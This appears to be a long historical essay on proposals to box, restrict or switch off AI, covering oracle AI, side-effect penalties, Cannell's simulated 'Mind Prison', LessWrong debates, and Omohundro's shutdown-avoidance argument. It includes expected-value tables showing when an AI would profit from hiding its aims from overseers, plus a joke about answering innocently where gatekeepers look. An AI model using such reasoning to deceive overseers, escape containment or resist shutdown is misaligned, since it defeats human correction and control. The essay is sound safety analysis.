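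Yudkowsky was right about the search, but it also matters what the search is for. A chess program searches a vast number of positions for a narrow target without affecting anything outside the board. A system is dangerous if it searches among ways of changing the world, or treats more computers and data as means to better answers. He said that an oracle would need to acquire information and rewrite itself, and one that did so freely would be dangerous. In the comments, Shane Legg, who had written a thesis on machine intelligence and would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, raised the separate question of whether every useful oracle must do so.

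Legg described a machine that takes in data, updates an enormous table of probabilities for people to consult, and stops. He wrote that the machine would not try to get more data or want to be more accurate, and that it was just a very fancy version of GZIP, the file-compression program. (Compressing data well requires predicting it well.) He thought the danger came from the users, who might notice that a small change to let the machine gather its own data would improve its predictions. Something like this has since happened with language models, which began as predictors of text and now search the web and run programs for their users.

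Yudkowsky said he wouldn't call a device like Legg's impossible, because people use that knee-jerk answer to avoid thinking about Friendly AI. But he was "extremely doubtful" of any passively safe superintelligence, for two reasons. If somebody asked Legg's machine what a typical unFriendly AI would do, it might have to run one to predict it. And if the machine searched through arbitrary programs for better ways to compress its data, the best program it found might itself be a self-improving AI, or might break into other computers through the machine's internet connection.

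Legg conceded that running arbitrary programs could be a problem, but said his machine would apply a fixed statistical method to a huge amount of data and might fall short of a true oracle. Yudkowsky then asked whether it could infer Newton's laws. Legg thought the simplest version couldn't, but a better one could approximate their effect on its forecasts. He said it could also find patterns in financial markets, work that had earned one investor $3 billion the year before.

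This was one of the best exchanges about containment in those years, because each side had to say what it would give up. A machine that can't invent new programs is safer but less able to discover anything. By the end, Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the safe version would be useful, which people could investigate.

A search can also go wrong without any scheming. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, a later essay, begins with an evil AI that designs attractive futures for people to choose from, then argues that the same problem can arise without one. If some bad futures look wonderful, a strong enough search for wonderful-looking futures may find one, whatever criteria it uses. This argument supports Yudkowsky's reply better than his own remarks about goals do. It applies most to questions whose answers people can judge only by their appeal, and hardly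 at all to questions whose answers are easy to check.

In the essay, Yudkowsky also asked whether the oracle would care about the consequences of its answers and warn its users of harm. Many years later, two commenters debated this by imagining two rooms, one with an oracle that solves biology problems and one with scientists, that both give the same answers. The first commenter thought society would be equally responsible for checking the results in either case. The second replied that a scientist who noticed that a protein could destroy the world would mention it, whereas an oracle built only to meet the request might not. The first answered that people already know search engines don't vet what they find. Both points are valid, and together they suggest using an oracle only where someone can test its answers before anybody relies on them.

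### No effects at all

The newcomer next proposes to keep the AI in a solid box, so that it can affect the world only by talking. Yudkowsky answered this in a few lines, though ten years earlier he had given four reasons over several paragraphs. He referred to the AI-Box experiment and to *That Alien Message*, and asked when the reader had last downloaded a security patch for their brain.

The newcomer's last idea was to make harmlessness part of the AI's goal by counting any effect on the world, except through answers given to the programmers, as infinitely bad. Yudkowsky replied that thinking is itself a physical process. Electrons move and disks spin, and their gravity shifts objects outside the computer by perhaps the width of a neutron. Small disturbances can grow, as in the butterfly effect. Since the AI can't avoid affecting the world, it can't satisfy the goal.

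Suppose that the AI has three options. It can stay silent, give an answer worth 100 points from the data it has, or seize the local power grid to run a longer computation and give an answer worth 105. The table scores each option under the newcomer's rule and under a milder one. The milder rule ignores side effects up to one unit and subtracts one point for each unit beyond that. (All the numbers are invented.)

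| Option | Worth of answer | Side effects | Score, infinite penalty | Score, finite penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 0 | 0.001 | −∞ | 0 |
| Answer from stored data | 100 | 0.001 | −∞ | 100 |
| Seize the grid, then answer | 105 | 1,000 | −∞ | −894 |

Under the newcomer's rule, all three options score minus infinity. The AI has no reason to prefer silence to seizing the grid, so its choice depends on an arbitrary detail of its programming, such as which option is listed first. Yudkowsky's objection is correct. He added that even a tiny unavoidable chance of an infinite loss ruins the scheme, since a trillionth of infinity is still infinity.

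The milder rule avoids the objection because the AI can now rank its options, so it gives the answer and leaves the grid alone. It can rank them mainly because the penalty is finite, and it could do so even without the threshold. If the penalty were infinite, adding a threshold wouldn't help, because every option has some tiny chance of crossing it.

The objection refutes the proposal in the script but not the general idea of penalising side effects. Yudkowsky called the proposal silly, though he said he had heard people make it. Neither he nor the newcomer in the script mentions a finite penalty.

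Yudkowsky's deeper objection still applies, because someone has to define a side effect. If the programmers count every later difference in the world, the butterfly effect may give all three options a million units each, with seizing the grid adding a thousand more. The ranking stays the same, since the extra million lowers every score equally. But if the measure has a maximum, and a world with different weather already counts as completely changed, then seizing the grid adds no penalty, and the AI will do it for five points. The programmers need a measure that separates taking over a power station from jiggling the air, and he argued that this boundary doesn't exist in nature. People divide the world into objects and notable events, and a superintelligence might divide it differently. Researchers later tried to define such a measure mathematically.

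*AI that doesn't want to get out*, which was on LessWrong by March 2011, proposed a different kind of limit. A question-answering machine has a week to invent a cure for AIDS and ten thousand cubic metres in which it may do anything it wants. The cure must not affect anything more than is strictly necessary. The proposer didn't think the safeguard was invincible, but hoped it might help in combination with others. Because the AI is allowed some effects within its space, its options no longer all look equally terrible, but somebody still has to define what counts as crossing the boundary.

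The newcomer deliberately exempted the AI's answers from this kind of penalty. If the AI can persuade a listener to seize the grid on its behalf, it gets its 105 points without any penalty. Brown's worry about traps in the output therefore still applies even if side effects are measured perfectly.

### Bostrom's oracle and two bits of safety

Yudkowsky wrote that it is a large Friendly AI problem to specify an oracle that answers the programmers' questions as they meant them and does nothing else. He said he was not claiming that nobody could build one. He thought newcomers who saw the oracle as a way to skip that problem had only moved it to a later step. His clearest example was the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" An oracle that can answer it correctly must already contain a solution to Friendly AI, but it doesn't follow that an oracle for questions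 about metals or proteins needs one.

The first commenter, pdf23ds, asked whether making the first Friendly AI an oracle would be a worthwhile extra precaution, or would be like adding two bits of safety to a theory that already gave fifty. Yudkowsky answered that Nick Bostrom thought the idea might be important, and that Bostrom was one of the few people he didn't disagree with lightly, even in Yudkowsky's own field. So every year or so he reconsidered how much safety the idea would add. He said it should properly be called "Friendly Oracle AI", since its builders would have to do all the same theoretical work as for any other Friendly AI.

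If each bit of safety halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits cut it to about one in a quadrillion. Two more bits would not be worth adding to a theory that already supplied fifty, but nobody had such a theory, and Yudkowsky had already abandoned most of his own. If a theory leaves an even chance of disaster, two more bits reduce it to one in eight, which is well worth having. Another commenter suggested that the builders could ask a Friendly oracle to review their plans for a freer AI, since a bug that would be fatal in the freer AI might be survivable in the oracle. Jimmy Wales had wanted his jail for much the same purpose.

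Legg's general view also favoured partial safeguards. In other comments to Yudkowsky, he predicted that proving an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so somebody else would probably build one before the proof was finished. He wanted to "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and preferred one that would probably kill everyone to one that almost certainly would. Yudkowsky had reason to agree, since he had insisted on comparing risks in this way in 2001.

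A commenter named Peter complained that the essay showed how easy it is to overlook risks but did not try to evaluate the best possible oracle. He asked how hard Yudkowsky had tried to find out what Bostrom had in mind, whether the oracle would use English or something as exact as a programming language, and whether its keepers would restrict the questions. He could imagine a range of designs, starting with an ordinary tool for checking software. Yudkowsky replied that the best possible oracle was a Friendly one whose builders had skipped none of the hard problems. He thus addressed only the most ambitious design in Peter's range and passed over the modest ones that a laboratory might manage. Bostrom's institute in Oxford later studied those in papers such as *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*.

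### Somebody else's robots

Tim Tyler objected instead that an AI that only gives advice has to wait for people to act on it, so its owners would soon be overrun by an army of robots belonging to someone less cautious. A commenter named Kaj made a similar point and thought it easier for people to grasp than the one Yudkowsky was making. Yudkowsky had already made this slowdown argument in 1998. It works only if a rival is close behind and machines that act alone have a large advantage.

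One reader had just written four paragraphs about their own "wonderful safe AI" when Tyler's comment appeared. Instead of the design, the reader posted the conclusion that a safe AI would be dangerous because it was safe, and that people would have to rush "just when it's more important than ever to think twice". Abandoned proposals usually leave no trace, so this is a rare record of a reply stopping one. The reader dropped the design after thinking about Tyler's objection and finding it frightening. But the objection would apply to any cautious design, so it didn't show that this one had no merit, and nobody else got to read the four paragraphs and judge them.

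Another commenter argued that the objection applied to Friendly AI too. If AI researchers won't cooperate, a careless group will finish before Friendly AI is built, and if they will, they can just as easily agree to build only oracles. Someone replied that nobody yet knew who would have to cooperate. A better answer available to Yudkowsky's side was that the two plans need cooperation for different lengths of time. An agreement to build only oracles has to last as long as anyone can build something else, whereas a Friendly AI, once built, could prevent others from launching dangerous AIs. That answer works only for people who are willing to let one machine police all the others.

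Aron, a commenter who didn't want one machine in charge, suggested creating many AIs with different goals that would watch and report on each other. Carl Shulman, who later wrote guest posts for the blog, replied that the AIs might do better by forming a coalition and dividing the spoils, and that the coalition was unlikely to include ordinary humans.

Robin Hanson disagreed, writing that the institutions people use to cooperate make it hard to exclude anyone from the benefits, so humans would benefit too if AIs used similar institutions. Shulman answered that governments exclude people all the time, citing North Korea, which can let its citizens starve as long as it pays its soldiers. Rulers usually keep their subjects alive because they can tax their work, and that reason disappears if human work no longer covers the cost of subsistence. Hanson replied that such countries are poor, so the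 first AIs are unlikely to appear there. This is true, but it doesn't address the value of human work.

### Hanson's alternative to a box

Hanson's main contribution that year was about competition. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to take over the world. Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better tools to make still better ones, and he understood where computers were going long before most people. His team lost most of its funding a few years later and never became dominant. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

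If progress depends on a large community, as Hanson argued, a boxed AI will improve slowly because it has no community, though Hanson didn't apply the argument to boxes himself. Yudkowsky's story avoids this problem by putting an entire civilisation inside the box and giving it half a billion years.

On 16 November 2008, Hanson listed factors that make one competitor more or less likely to dominate the rest. Information leaks, shared standards, antitrust action and firms owning parts of each other narrow the gap between competitors, while laws that prevent sharing widen it. He wrote that people who feared domination by one AI should promote whatever narrows the gap, but none of his factors restrains the AI itself.

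Letting information spread among AI developers, so that none gets far ahead, is an alternative to boxing, and the two sometimes conflict. A company that isolates its AI and swears its staff to secrecy also stops information from leaking, so it may get further ahead of its competitors. Eugen Leitl's 2002 proposals would have mixed effects. Breaking up monopolies would keep competitors level, but strict containment rules might keep them from learning from each other.

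Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and suggested several more, including that an AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against its rivals. Leitl had wanted to secure networks for nearly the same reason.

In 2019 Hanson still thought it was the wrong time to put much effort into AI risk, because people would know more later, according to *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, AI Impacts' summary and transcript of an interview with him.

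### A page to link to

*Dreams of Friendliness* became a standard reference. The LessWrong copy lists later pages that link to it, including about thirty comments. Six of those comments, written between March 2011 and February 2012, are on posts with titles such as *Is it possible to build a safe oracle AI?*, *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* and *Superintelligent AGI in a box*. The list doesn't show whether the link came with an argument, or whether the commenter was defending or attacking an oracle.

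The linked page offered more than the AI-Box page had. Yudkowsky gave reasons that readers could check, and Legg and Peter criticised the script in comments on the same page. But a reader who skipped the comments would have encountered only a newcomer who believes in infinite penalties. The last proposal Yudkowsky described in the essay was from "some random guy with poor grammar" on an email list, who wanted to keep a boxed AI content by letting it think it was punishing its enemies.

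## Two downvoted proposals on LessWrong, 2010

By 2010, a LessWrong regular could answer a proposal to box an AI by linking to the AI-Box experiment or *That Alien Message*, and could also downvote it without comment. Voters seldom gave their reasons. Some reasons are on record from that year because regulars disagreed openly about how one proposal was treated, and the man who posted another demanded better answers than he was getting.

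### zero call and the physical restraints

In January 2010, in a thread called "Advice for AI makers", a member with the username zero call suggested physical restraints. A regular called orthonormal recommended *That Alien Message* to zero call but also objected to the voting, which had brought the comment's score to minus two.

orthonormal wrote that many regulars felt they had answered this question long ago, but that zero call had asked politely and could have learned of the AI-Box experiment only by reading a great deal of the archive. "Think before you downvote, especially with new users!" orthonormal added. Another member, AdeleneDawner, pointed out that zero call wasn't very new. They had been commenting since November and had little karma because their comments had drawn almost as many downvotes as upvotes. orthonormal conceded this but thought the downvotes still seemed to signal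 disagreement.

A score of minus two may reflect only two downvotes, so it doesn't show broad hostility. The complaint is still significant because nine months earlier Yudkowsky had advised members to downvote even when they worried that they were doing so only because they disagreed.

One downvoter, addressed in the thread as Vladimir and very probably the prolific commenter Vladimir Nesov, said disagreement was not his reason for downvoting. He wasn't convinced that the case against boxes was as certain as people usually claimed. He argued that an enormous possible loss could justify worrying about an outcome but couldn't make it more probable.

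This is a good point that people on these forums seldom made. If a box has a one in ten chance of failing, and failure would kill everyone, its keepers should worry a great deal, even though the box will probably hold. Someone who thinks only about the loss can easily start talking as if the box were sure to fail.

Nesov had downvoted the comment because he thought it irrelevant at that stage. In his view, nobody could say anything useful about how to restrain a dangerous AI until someone knew how to build one. He compared the comment to advice on what colour to paint a spaceship, given when people still think the Earth stands on a giant turtle, and wrote, "It's not a sane kind of advice."

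The comparison is flawed because it applies to almost any advice for AI makers, including advice to get the AI's goals right. A locked room or a missing network cable depends less on how the AI works than a theory of its goals does. Nesov could have replied that the theory might take decades and so had to be started early, while a laboratory could add a lock at the end. That is a reason to work on goals first, but a weaker reason to downvote someone for mentioning locks in response to a request for advice.

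orthonormal answered that zero call's comment would look like a reasonable contribution to anyone who had never heard of the AI-Box experiment. Only when people realise that "object-level methods of restraining a transhuman intelligence are probably doomed", orthonormal wrote, do they know that "we must focus so precisely on getting its goals right". (Object-level methods are direct ones, such as walls, cables and switches.)

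In this version of the regulars' doctrine, an AI's goals matter because restraints on it will fail. A newcomer therefore has to consider restraints and give up on them before the rest of the argument makes sense. Regulars who punish people for bringing up restraints are punishing them for taking the first step in that argument.

orthonormal also wrote "probably", which leaves room for a restraint as a backup. Nesov's doubts about certainty and orthonormal's "probably" were both milder than the impression a newcomer would get from a negative score and a link.

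Another member, who had suggested isolated virtual worlds earlier in the thread, then asked both of them for details of the AI-Box experiment and said zero call's idea was much the same as the virtual worlds. This member thought the experiment made "huge assumptions", including that the AI and the gatekeeper share a language. The member argued that someone who only wanted to know whether a program was intelligent wouldn't need to talk to it, and could watch it find original solutions to problems in its own world.

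That gave another commenter the idea of testing a candidate Friendly AI in a contained world with no people in it. If the AI's values were right, it might have to invent humans, or something like them. The commenter did not know whether watching the AI without talking to it would close enough of the security holes.

This idea partly solves the problem of Carl Feynman's patient prisoner, because an AI that doesn't suspect anyone is watching has no reason to pretend. The test has other difficulties, since an AI whose goals refer to humans already has some information about them, and one that invents people might treat them badly. But in a few replies under a complaint about downvotes, members had moved from zero call's restraints to a kind of box that the AI-Box experiment had never tested.

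### AIs that believe they are human

Later that year Jacob Cannell (2010) proposed a box of this kind in much more detail. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, he suggested raising a community of AIs, loosely modelled on the human brain, inside a simulated world. They would rationally believe that they were human, and they wouldn't want to escape because they wouldn't believe there was anywhere to escape from. He compared the plan to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that his whole life is a television programme.

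Their operators could pause and rewind the world and listen to any AI's inner monologue as audio. The senders in *That Alien Message* use none of these powers. Cannell expected his version to be possible by about 2020 to 2030.

He sorted the AIs by what they might believe about a creator. He considered an atheist AI, one that believes only in its immediate surroundings, "inherently safe", and an agnostic one nearly as safe. By default, the operators would therefore give the world no visible flaws and avoid direct contact. They could still influence the world slightly through dreams, or by briefly taking control of a minor character.

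Cannell also described an openly religious world, in which the operators speak as "Omega", LessWrong's usual name for an all-knowing being in thought experiments. Omega would work miracles, issue ethical commands and promise heaven or hell. He worried that the AIs might become too obsessed with Omega to get any work done.

He wanted the AIs to help develop faster computers and a way of uploading human minds, but not to build AIs of their own, which might lead them to wonder about their own origins. The operators could therefore change the world's history and science to make AI seem much harder. They might run one world with weak computers for research on the brain, and another with powerful brains for research on computers. Eventually they could "promote" the most ethical AIs and reveal the truth.

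Cannell called such a world a "Mind Prison". He defined it as a simulation so detailed and consistent that minds up to some level of intelligence are very unlikely to form correct beliefs about the outside world and the people in it. He thought a mind would need such beliefs to escape. He conjectured that Mind Prisons could exist for very capable minds.

### "Naive security measures"

Readers voted the post down, and one of them explained why. This critic wrote that Cannell had been on the site for less than ten days, which wasn't long enough to know which ideas its members had already found fatally flawed. The critic counted his proposal among the "naive security measures that fail spectacularly against smarter-than-human general AI", and suggested asking whether a group of ten-year-olds could play the equivalent trick on a brilliant and manipulative adult.

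The critic regretted the "pretty brutal karma hit" for something that members could have discussed fruitfully on the Open Thread, a recurring post where anyone could comment on any subject. The critic planned to make the danger of newcomers losing karma much more prominent on the site's welcome page.

The comparison with children leaves out most of Cannell's design. To match it, the ten-year-olds would need to have controlled everything the adult had seen since birth, and be able to hear the adult's thoughts and rewind the day if the trick went wrong. But children wouldn't know which details an adult would find odd, and Cannell's operators would have the same trouble with AIs cleverer than they are. Hearing the AIs' thoughts and rewinding would help only while the operators could keep up. Cannell himself had said that as the AIs sped up, they would become harder to monitor and more likely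 to notice flaws.

Cannell replied that he cared less about karma than about the "lack of interesting replies" and the superior tone. This wasn't his first post, and he had already tried the idea out in a comment, where at least one person found it interesting. He had read the site for a long time before opening an account, and he knew both the posts on boxing and *That Alien Message*, which he admitted he should have linked to.

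He then explained that nobody in his simulated world would get a signal like the one in Yudkowsky's story. Information would enter the world only while the operators were building it. After that, it would only flow out. He considered an AI that knows about its operators a fundamentally different problem from one that doesn't know it is in a box.

He was right about this, and his change weakens two of the standard arguments. An AI can't set out to persuade a gatekeeper it has never imagined. It also can't deliberately hide a trap in its work, as Billy Brown had feared in 1998, if it doesn't know that its work reaches anyone outside. The change doesn't help if the software leaks, if a rival builds an unboxed AI first, or if the operators do something foolish with what they learn.

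Several of his own suggestions also break his rule that information should only flow out of the box. A booming voice from Omega, dreams and borrowed characters all carry information in. Only an atheist world that the operators never touch would follow the rule.

One reader wished they could upvote Cannell's explanation more than once. The critic apologised for making assumptions about Cannell and began to argue about the design itself.

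### Arguments about a box with no visible keeper

The critic's new objection was that a convincing godless world needs a very simple starting point, because intelligent inhabitants who traced their world back to something complicated would suspect a designer. Running a world from a simple start until it produced a civilisation would take far too much computing power. If the operators approximated the early history instead, the inhabitants could find traces of the shortcut.

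Cannell answered that the operators could use the physics of the real world and start only a few generations back. Or the AIs could believe they were a small colony, newly arrived on a spaceship. He accepted that the AIs could find traces but thought the critic grossly underestimated how hard that would be.

When Cannell asked how the critic could be sure of not living in a simulation, the critic ruled out only one written by "agents who are dumber than me". Someone asked whether that included stupid agents with very fast computers. The critic agreed that it shouldn't, and limited the claim to creators for whom computation uses a noticeable amount of resources. Creators with unlimited computing power could start from simple laws and wait, but Cannell's operators couldn't, so the objection still applied to his plan.

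Another member attacked the definition of a Mind Prison, arguing that nobody knows what a superintelligence would need to learn to escape and that Cannell had set the bar conveniently high. The hero of *The Truman Show* notices that something is fishy and pushes there until the arrangement collapses, without ever working out the truth from first principles.

Cannell said he had mentioned the film only to convey the idea. He argued that some prisons are provably secure, and gave the example of putting AIXI inside the video game Pac-Man. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, but Cannell said the game doesn't contain enough information for it to learn about anything as complicated as humans. A sceptic asked how he could be sure, since AIXI might learn a lot about whoever was "pulling the strings" if it played enough games.

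Each of them was right about a different game. AIXI uses Solomonoff induction, in which each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its weight. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "the maze is all there is" takes 1,000 bits to describe and "people in a larger universe are running the maze on a computer" takes 1,100. The longer explanation starts out 2^100 (about 10^30) times less likely. If the two predict exactly the same events, that ratio never changes, however long AIXI plays.

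But if a person is moving the ghosts, that person's habits will affect how they move. Each time the larger explanation gives what happens next twice the probability that the smaller one does, it gains one bit on the smaller one. After 100 such moves, it has closed the 100-bit gap and the two are equally probable. Cannell's argument therefore covers only a game sealed off from outside influence, and the researchers he wanted would need a far richer world than Pac-Man.

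Cannell also relied too much on the AIs' lack of certainty. An AI may act on a possibility it thinks unlikely if the stakes are high enough. Cannell himself wrote, when discussing Omega, that for some agents a small probability of infinite reward or punishment might outweigh everything else. It was inconsistent to count on that reasoning to motivate his religious AIs while assuming that his atheist AIs would never use it.

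Cannell thought that people probably live in a simulation. He had noticed no flaw in the world around him, but he accepted the simulation argument, which holds roughly that if civilisations run enough simulations of minds like ours, most minds like ours are in one. The inhabitants of a simulated world could make the same argument if they were advanced enough to study brains and computers. Cannell defended his proposal by saying that he still couldn't learn much about whatever lay outside. That would make an escape hard to plan, but an AI that only suspected it was in a simulation might already behave differently.

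Some readers joked about escaping from our own world, as if it were a simulation too. One wrote that the post had made them think people should try to hack their way out, but warned against it because whoever was running the world would delete them. Another replied that the right answer was "not yet", and recommended thinking it through quietly while giving the innocent answer on public forums, where gatekeepers would find it easiest to look. A cautious AI that had guessed it was in a simulation would do the same, though Cannell's operators could still catch it if they could really read its thoughts.

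### Microscopes and usefulness

Cannell called one commenter's reply the "most cogent" so far. The commenter argued that games look realistic because players can't build a microscope, a telescope or a particle accelerator in them. A race of curious AIs, thinking faster than the operators, would build all three and find the flaws. Players accept the wall at the edge of a level because they know it is a game, but the AIs would keep pushing at it.

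Cannell answered that the computer would only need to simulate what someone was observing. An eye takes in a limited amount of information per second, whether it is looking at the stars or into a microscope. He offered dreaming as proof that a brain can produce a convincing world with no more machinery than it uses for thinking.

His answer deals with the work of drawing the pictures, but scientists also keep records. If the computer invents each measurement when somebody looks, it has to make the result agree with every earlier related measurement from any laboratory. Dreams aren't this consistent, and they convince people partly because dreamers are bad at noticing contradictions.

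The commenter also overstated the case by insisting that the AIs would find any flaw, however small. Scientists live with anomalies for decades and seldom conclude that the universe is a simulation. How long the illusion would last depends on how much physics the AIs do, and Cannell wanted them to do a lot.

The same commenter also questioned how useful the AIs would be. A simulated world wouldn't match the real one exactly, so a cure for cancer discovered there might not work here. People would have to test everything, and much of the benefit of fast AIs would disappear. Johnicolas, another member, added that the AIs might try to solve their problems by building their own simulation and handing the work to its inhabitants, which would bring nobody closer to an answer.

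Cannell had already planned to make AI harder to develop inside the simulation, but he admitted in his post that too much tampering would make the inhabitants less useful for research on computers and uploading. Making the AIs' world more like the real one makes their discoveries more useful, but it also lets them work out more about the people who might have built it. The plan is most promising for problems that need little knowledge of the real world, such as proving theorems, and for observing how an AI behaves when it doesn't know it is being watched.

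One critic compared the plan to using the key locked inside a box to unlock the box. By the time anyone could build a convincing world full of deliberately designed minds, they would have little left to learn from running it. Cannell expected film and game companies to develop most of the simulation technology for their own reasons, which partly answers the objection, but those companies wouldn't supply the minds.

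Another commenter pointed out that Cannell was proposing to put "an entire civilization into a jar for economic gain". Cannell admitted that he hadn't considered the moral implications. The stock replies to boxing proposals didn't cover this objection, since his box would hold, rather than a single machine, a population that believed itself human.

Not everyone addressed the difference Cannell had pointed out. One member liked the sandbox as an extra measure but wouldn't "remotely consider it safe", because humans are not secure and the AI would presumably talk its creators into releasing it. Cannell objected that this was a leap of faith if the AI didn't believe it had creators. The member had applied the argument from the AI-Box experiment to a design that removed its main condition. Still, the two barely disagreed about what to do, since Cannell had also called his idea an additional safeguard.

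Much of the rest of the thread on *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* was about whether the human brain is close to the best possible design. Cannell thought its learning method might be, while a member called wedrifid found such reverence "comical". Cannell guessed a computer might beat the best human Go players in about five years, which another member considered optimistic. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, about five and a half years later.

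### Votes, the archive and the welcome page

The regulars had three ways to discourage a proposal they considered old. They could vote it down or refer its author to earlier discussions, but only after it was posted. A warning on the welcome page might reach newcomers before they posted.

Together these amounted to a rule that people should know the standard answers before they propose a restraint. The rule makes sense for a busy forum, which can't repeat the same argument for each new arrival. But it is fair only if somebody checks that the new proposal really is an old one. In Cannell's case, the critic checked after Cannell complained, and by then, Cannell said, he had lost all his karma.

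Regulars also misjudged both members' experience. orthonormal defended zero call as a newcomer and had to correct this. The critic, explaining the votes, assumed Cannell was new and hadn't read the archive, and had to apologise. Anyone could read LessWrong without an account, so an account's age was a poor guide to what its owner had read.

The archive was also a weaker authority than the critic implied. People had "established" fatal flaws in a box where the AI talks to a single gatekeeper, or had at least shown that the gatekeeper might give in. Nothing had been established about an AI that doesn't know it has keepers, and nobody had tested even the nearest earlier case, Colin Hales's isolated AI. Cannell could not have learned from the archive whether his idea would work.

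The critic appears to have changed the welcome page. The apology to Cannell ended by saying that the critic "still really needed to add that bit to the Welcome post, though", which implies that the new passage was already there. Since it concerned the loss of karma, it probably advised newcomers to try out a first topic on the Open Thread, and it may not have mentioned boxes. Such advice could spare newcomers some downvotes, but it would also move an unusual proposal from its own post to a comment among hundreds, where fewer people would find it later. Cannell had in effect followed the advice before he received it, since he had already tried his idea in a comment.

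Another regular explained the votes differently, writing that LessWrong was about human rationality and was "the successor to Overcoming Bias, not the SL4 mailing list". This member thought AI could come up in discussion, but people should present their own ideas about Friendly AI elsewhere. Others disagreed. One thought the site should serve whatever interested its members and half-seriously proposed a second site called Less Less Wrong. Another wanted such subjects kept to the Open Threads, since SL4 and a mailing list about artificial general intelligence already existed.

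The rule about topics can't have been very strict if members had spent part of January advising AI makers. Even so, because of the rule, some people may have voted against Cannell's post without forming any opinion about whether the box would hold. Others may have disliked the subject, the length or the author's confidence. Cannell concluded that "at least now I know the unwritten rules". A member whose own post had once scored minus fifteen told him he would recover. Years later, Cannell wrote about simulated worlds for AIs again.

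A commenter who had little faith in boxing made the most practical suggestions. If Cannell insisted on a box, the commenter wrote, he should find a way to measure how complex the AIs had become and to detect signs that they suspected the truth. The simulation should then freeze automatically, without relying on a human to notice. The commenter also observed that people keep coming up with the idea of boxing, and proposed that LessWrong "should think about better and worse ways of boxing" instead of dismissing it, because somebody was likely to try it.

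## "Just unplug it" and the answers written into FAQs

People who proposed an off-switch generally trusted a person to notice trouble in time, unlike the commenter who wanted Cannell's simulation to freeze automatically. In a 1951 BBC talk, the mathematician Alan Turing had already mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. Cutting the power works on ordinary computers, so anyone who says it will fail on an AI has to explain what would be different.

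The stock reply is that an AI with almost any goal is less likely to achieve it if someone switches it off, so a capable AI would behave well until the switch no longer mattered. It might also have copies elsewhere, and people might depend on it too much to switch it off.

### Where the reply came from

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, gave the best-known statement of the argument about goals in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a chess-playing robot whose makers assume they can turn it off if something goes wrong. The robot can't win games while it is off, so if it plans ahead, it has a reason to stop them, even if nobody gave it a fear of death. The same reasoning applies to a machine whose goal is to cure cancer or prove theorems, which is why the reply covers "almost any goal".

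Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that an AI will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it. People who repeat the argument often omit that condition, which leaves room for an AI that accepts being switched off. Nate Soares and colleagues at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) tried to specify such an AI in *Corrigibility* (2015) but didn't find a design that fully satisfied them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an AI unsure of what its user wants can have a reason not to disable its off switch. If the user tries to switch it off, that is evidence that the AI was about to do something the user wouldn't like.

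A robot that openly resists being unplugged alerts everyone that something is wrong. A smarter one would give its makers no reason to unplug it until it could stop them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), but the idea appeared on the forums much earlier. In *That Alien Message*, for example, the humans pretend to be stupid while they plan their escape.

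Omohundro also warned that his chess robot would try to break into other machines and copy itself. Unlike the argument about goals, this warning depends on the AI's surroundings. A robot with no network connection can't copy itself to other machines unless somebody carries the copy out, so a box makes an off-switch more reliable. A box that would fail after a year may be good enough if someone presses the switch after a month. Much of the old discussion treated boxes and switches as separate proposals, each of which had to prevent disaster on its own.

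The argument about dependence comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Bill Joy's 2000 article in *Wired* quoted his prediction that people would come to rely on machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. On SL4 a year later, Carl Feynman's story of the five visitors showed how a public that wanted more cures might keep an AI running. Neither version requires the AI to scheme or even to be especially intelligent. No government could switch off its country's banking software for a week, for example, even though the software would not resist.

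### When hiding pays

Suppose an AI scores 100 if it keeps running and 0 if its overseers switch it off. (All the numbers here are invented.) If it openly pursues an aim they might object to, there is a 0.4 chance they will switch it off, so its expected score is 0.6 × 100, or 60.

The AI could hide its aim instead. It would lose 5 points by hiding, because it would have to spend some of its time on work it doesn't care about. It scores 95 if the overseers are fooled, and 0 if they find out and switch it off. If hiding works with probability *s*, its expected score is 95*s*. Hiding is better only if 95*s* is more than 60, so *s* must be above about 0.63.

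An AI that could fool its overseers half the time would expect 47.5 from hiding and would do better to act openly, while one that could fool them nine times in ten would expect 85.5 and would hide. Omohundro's argument applies equally to both, because both have the same reason to avoid being switched off. The stock reply therefore also has to assume that the AI is good at deceiving its overseers.

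The AI also has to judge its own ability correctly. An AI that could fool its overseers three times in ten, but thought it could fool them eight times in ten, would hide and usually get caught. The overseers would then learn what it wanted while they could still turn it off.

The threshold depends on how readily the overseers use the switch.

| Chance of shutdown if the AI acts openly | Expected score if open | Hiding pays only if *s* is above |
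|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.11 |

Strict overseers give even a poor liar a reason to lie, but strictness still helps. If *s* is 0.2, the AI hides under the strictest overseers in the table, and they catch it four times in five. Under the most lenient, it acts openly and survives nine times in ten. Strictness does make good behaviour weaker evidence of good aims, because an AI with bad aims now has a reason to behave well too. Once the AI is hiding, the overseers can improve their chances only by getting better at detecting deception.

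The longer an AI has to hide, the more likely its overseers are to catch it. If it has a 98% chance of getting through each month undetected, and the months are independent, its chance of lasting two years is 0.98^24, or about 62%. That is just below the threshold of 63%, so an AI that needed two years would do slightly better by acting openly. But the months may not be independent, because an AI that has worked out what the inspectors look for may pass every inspection.

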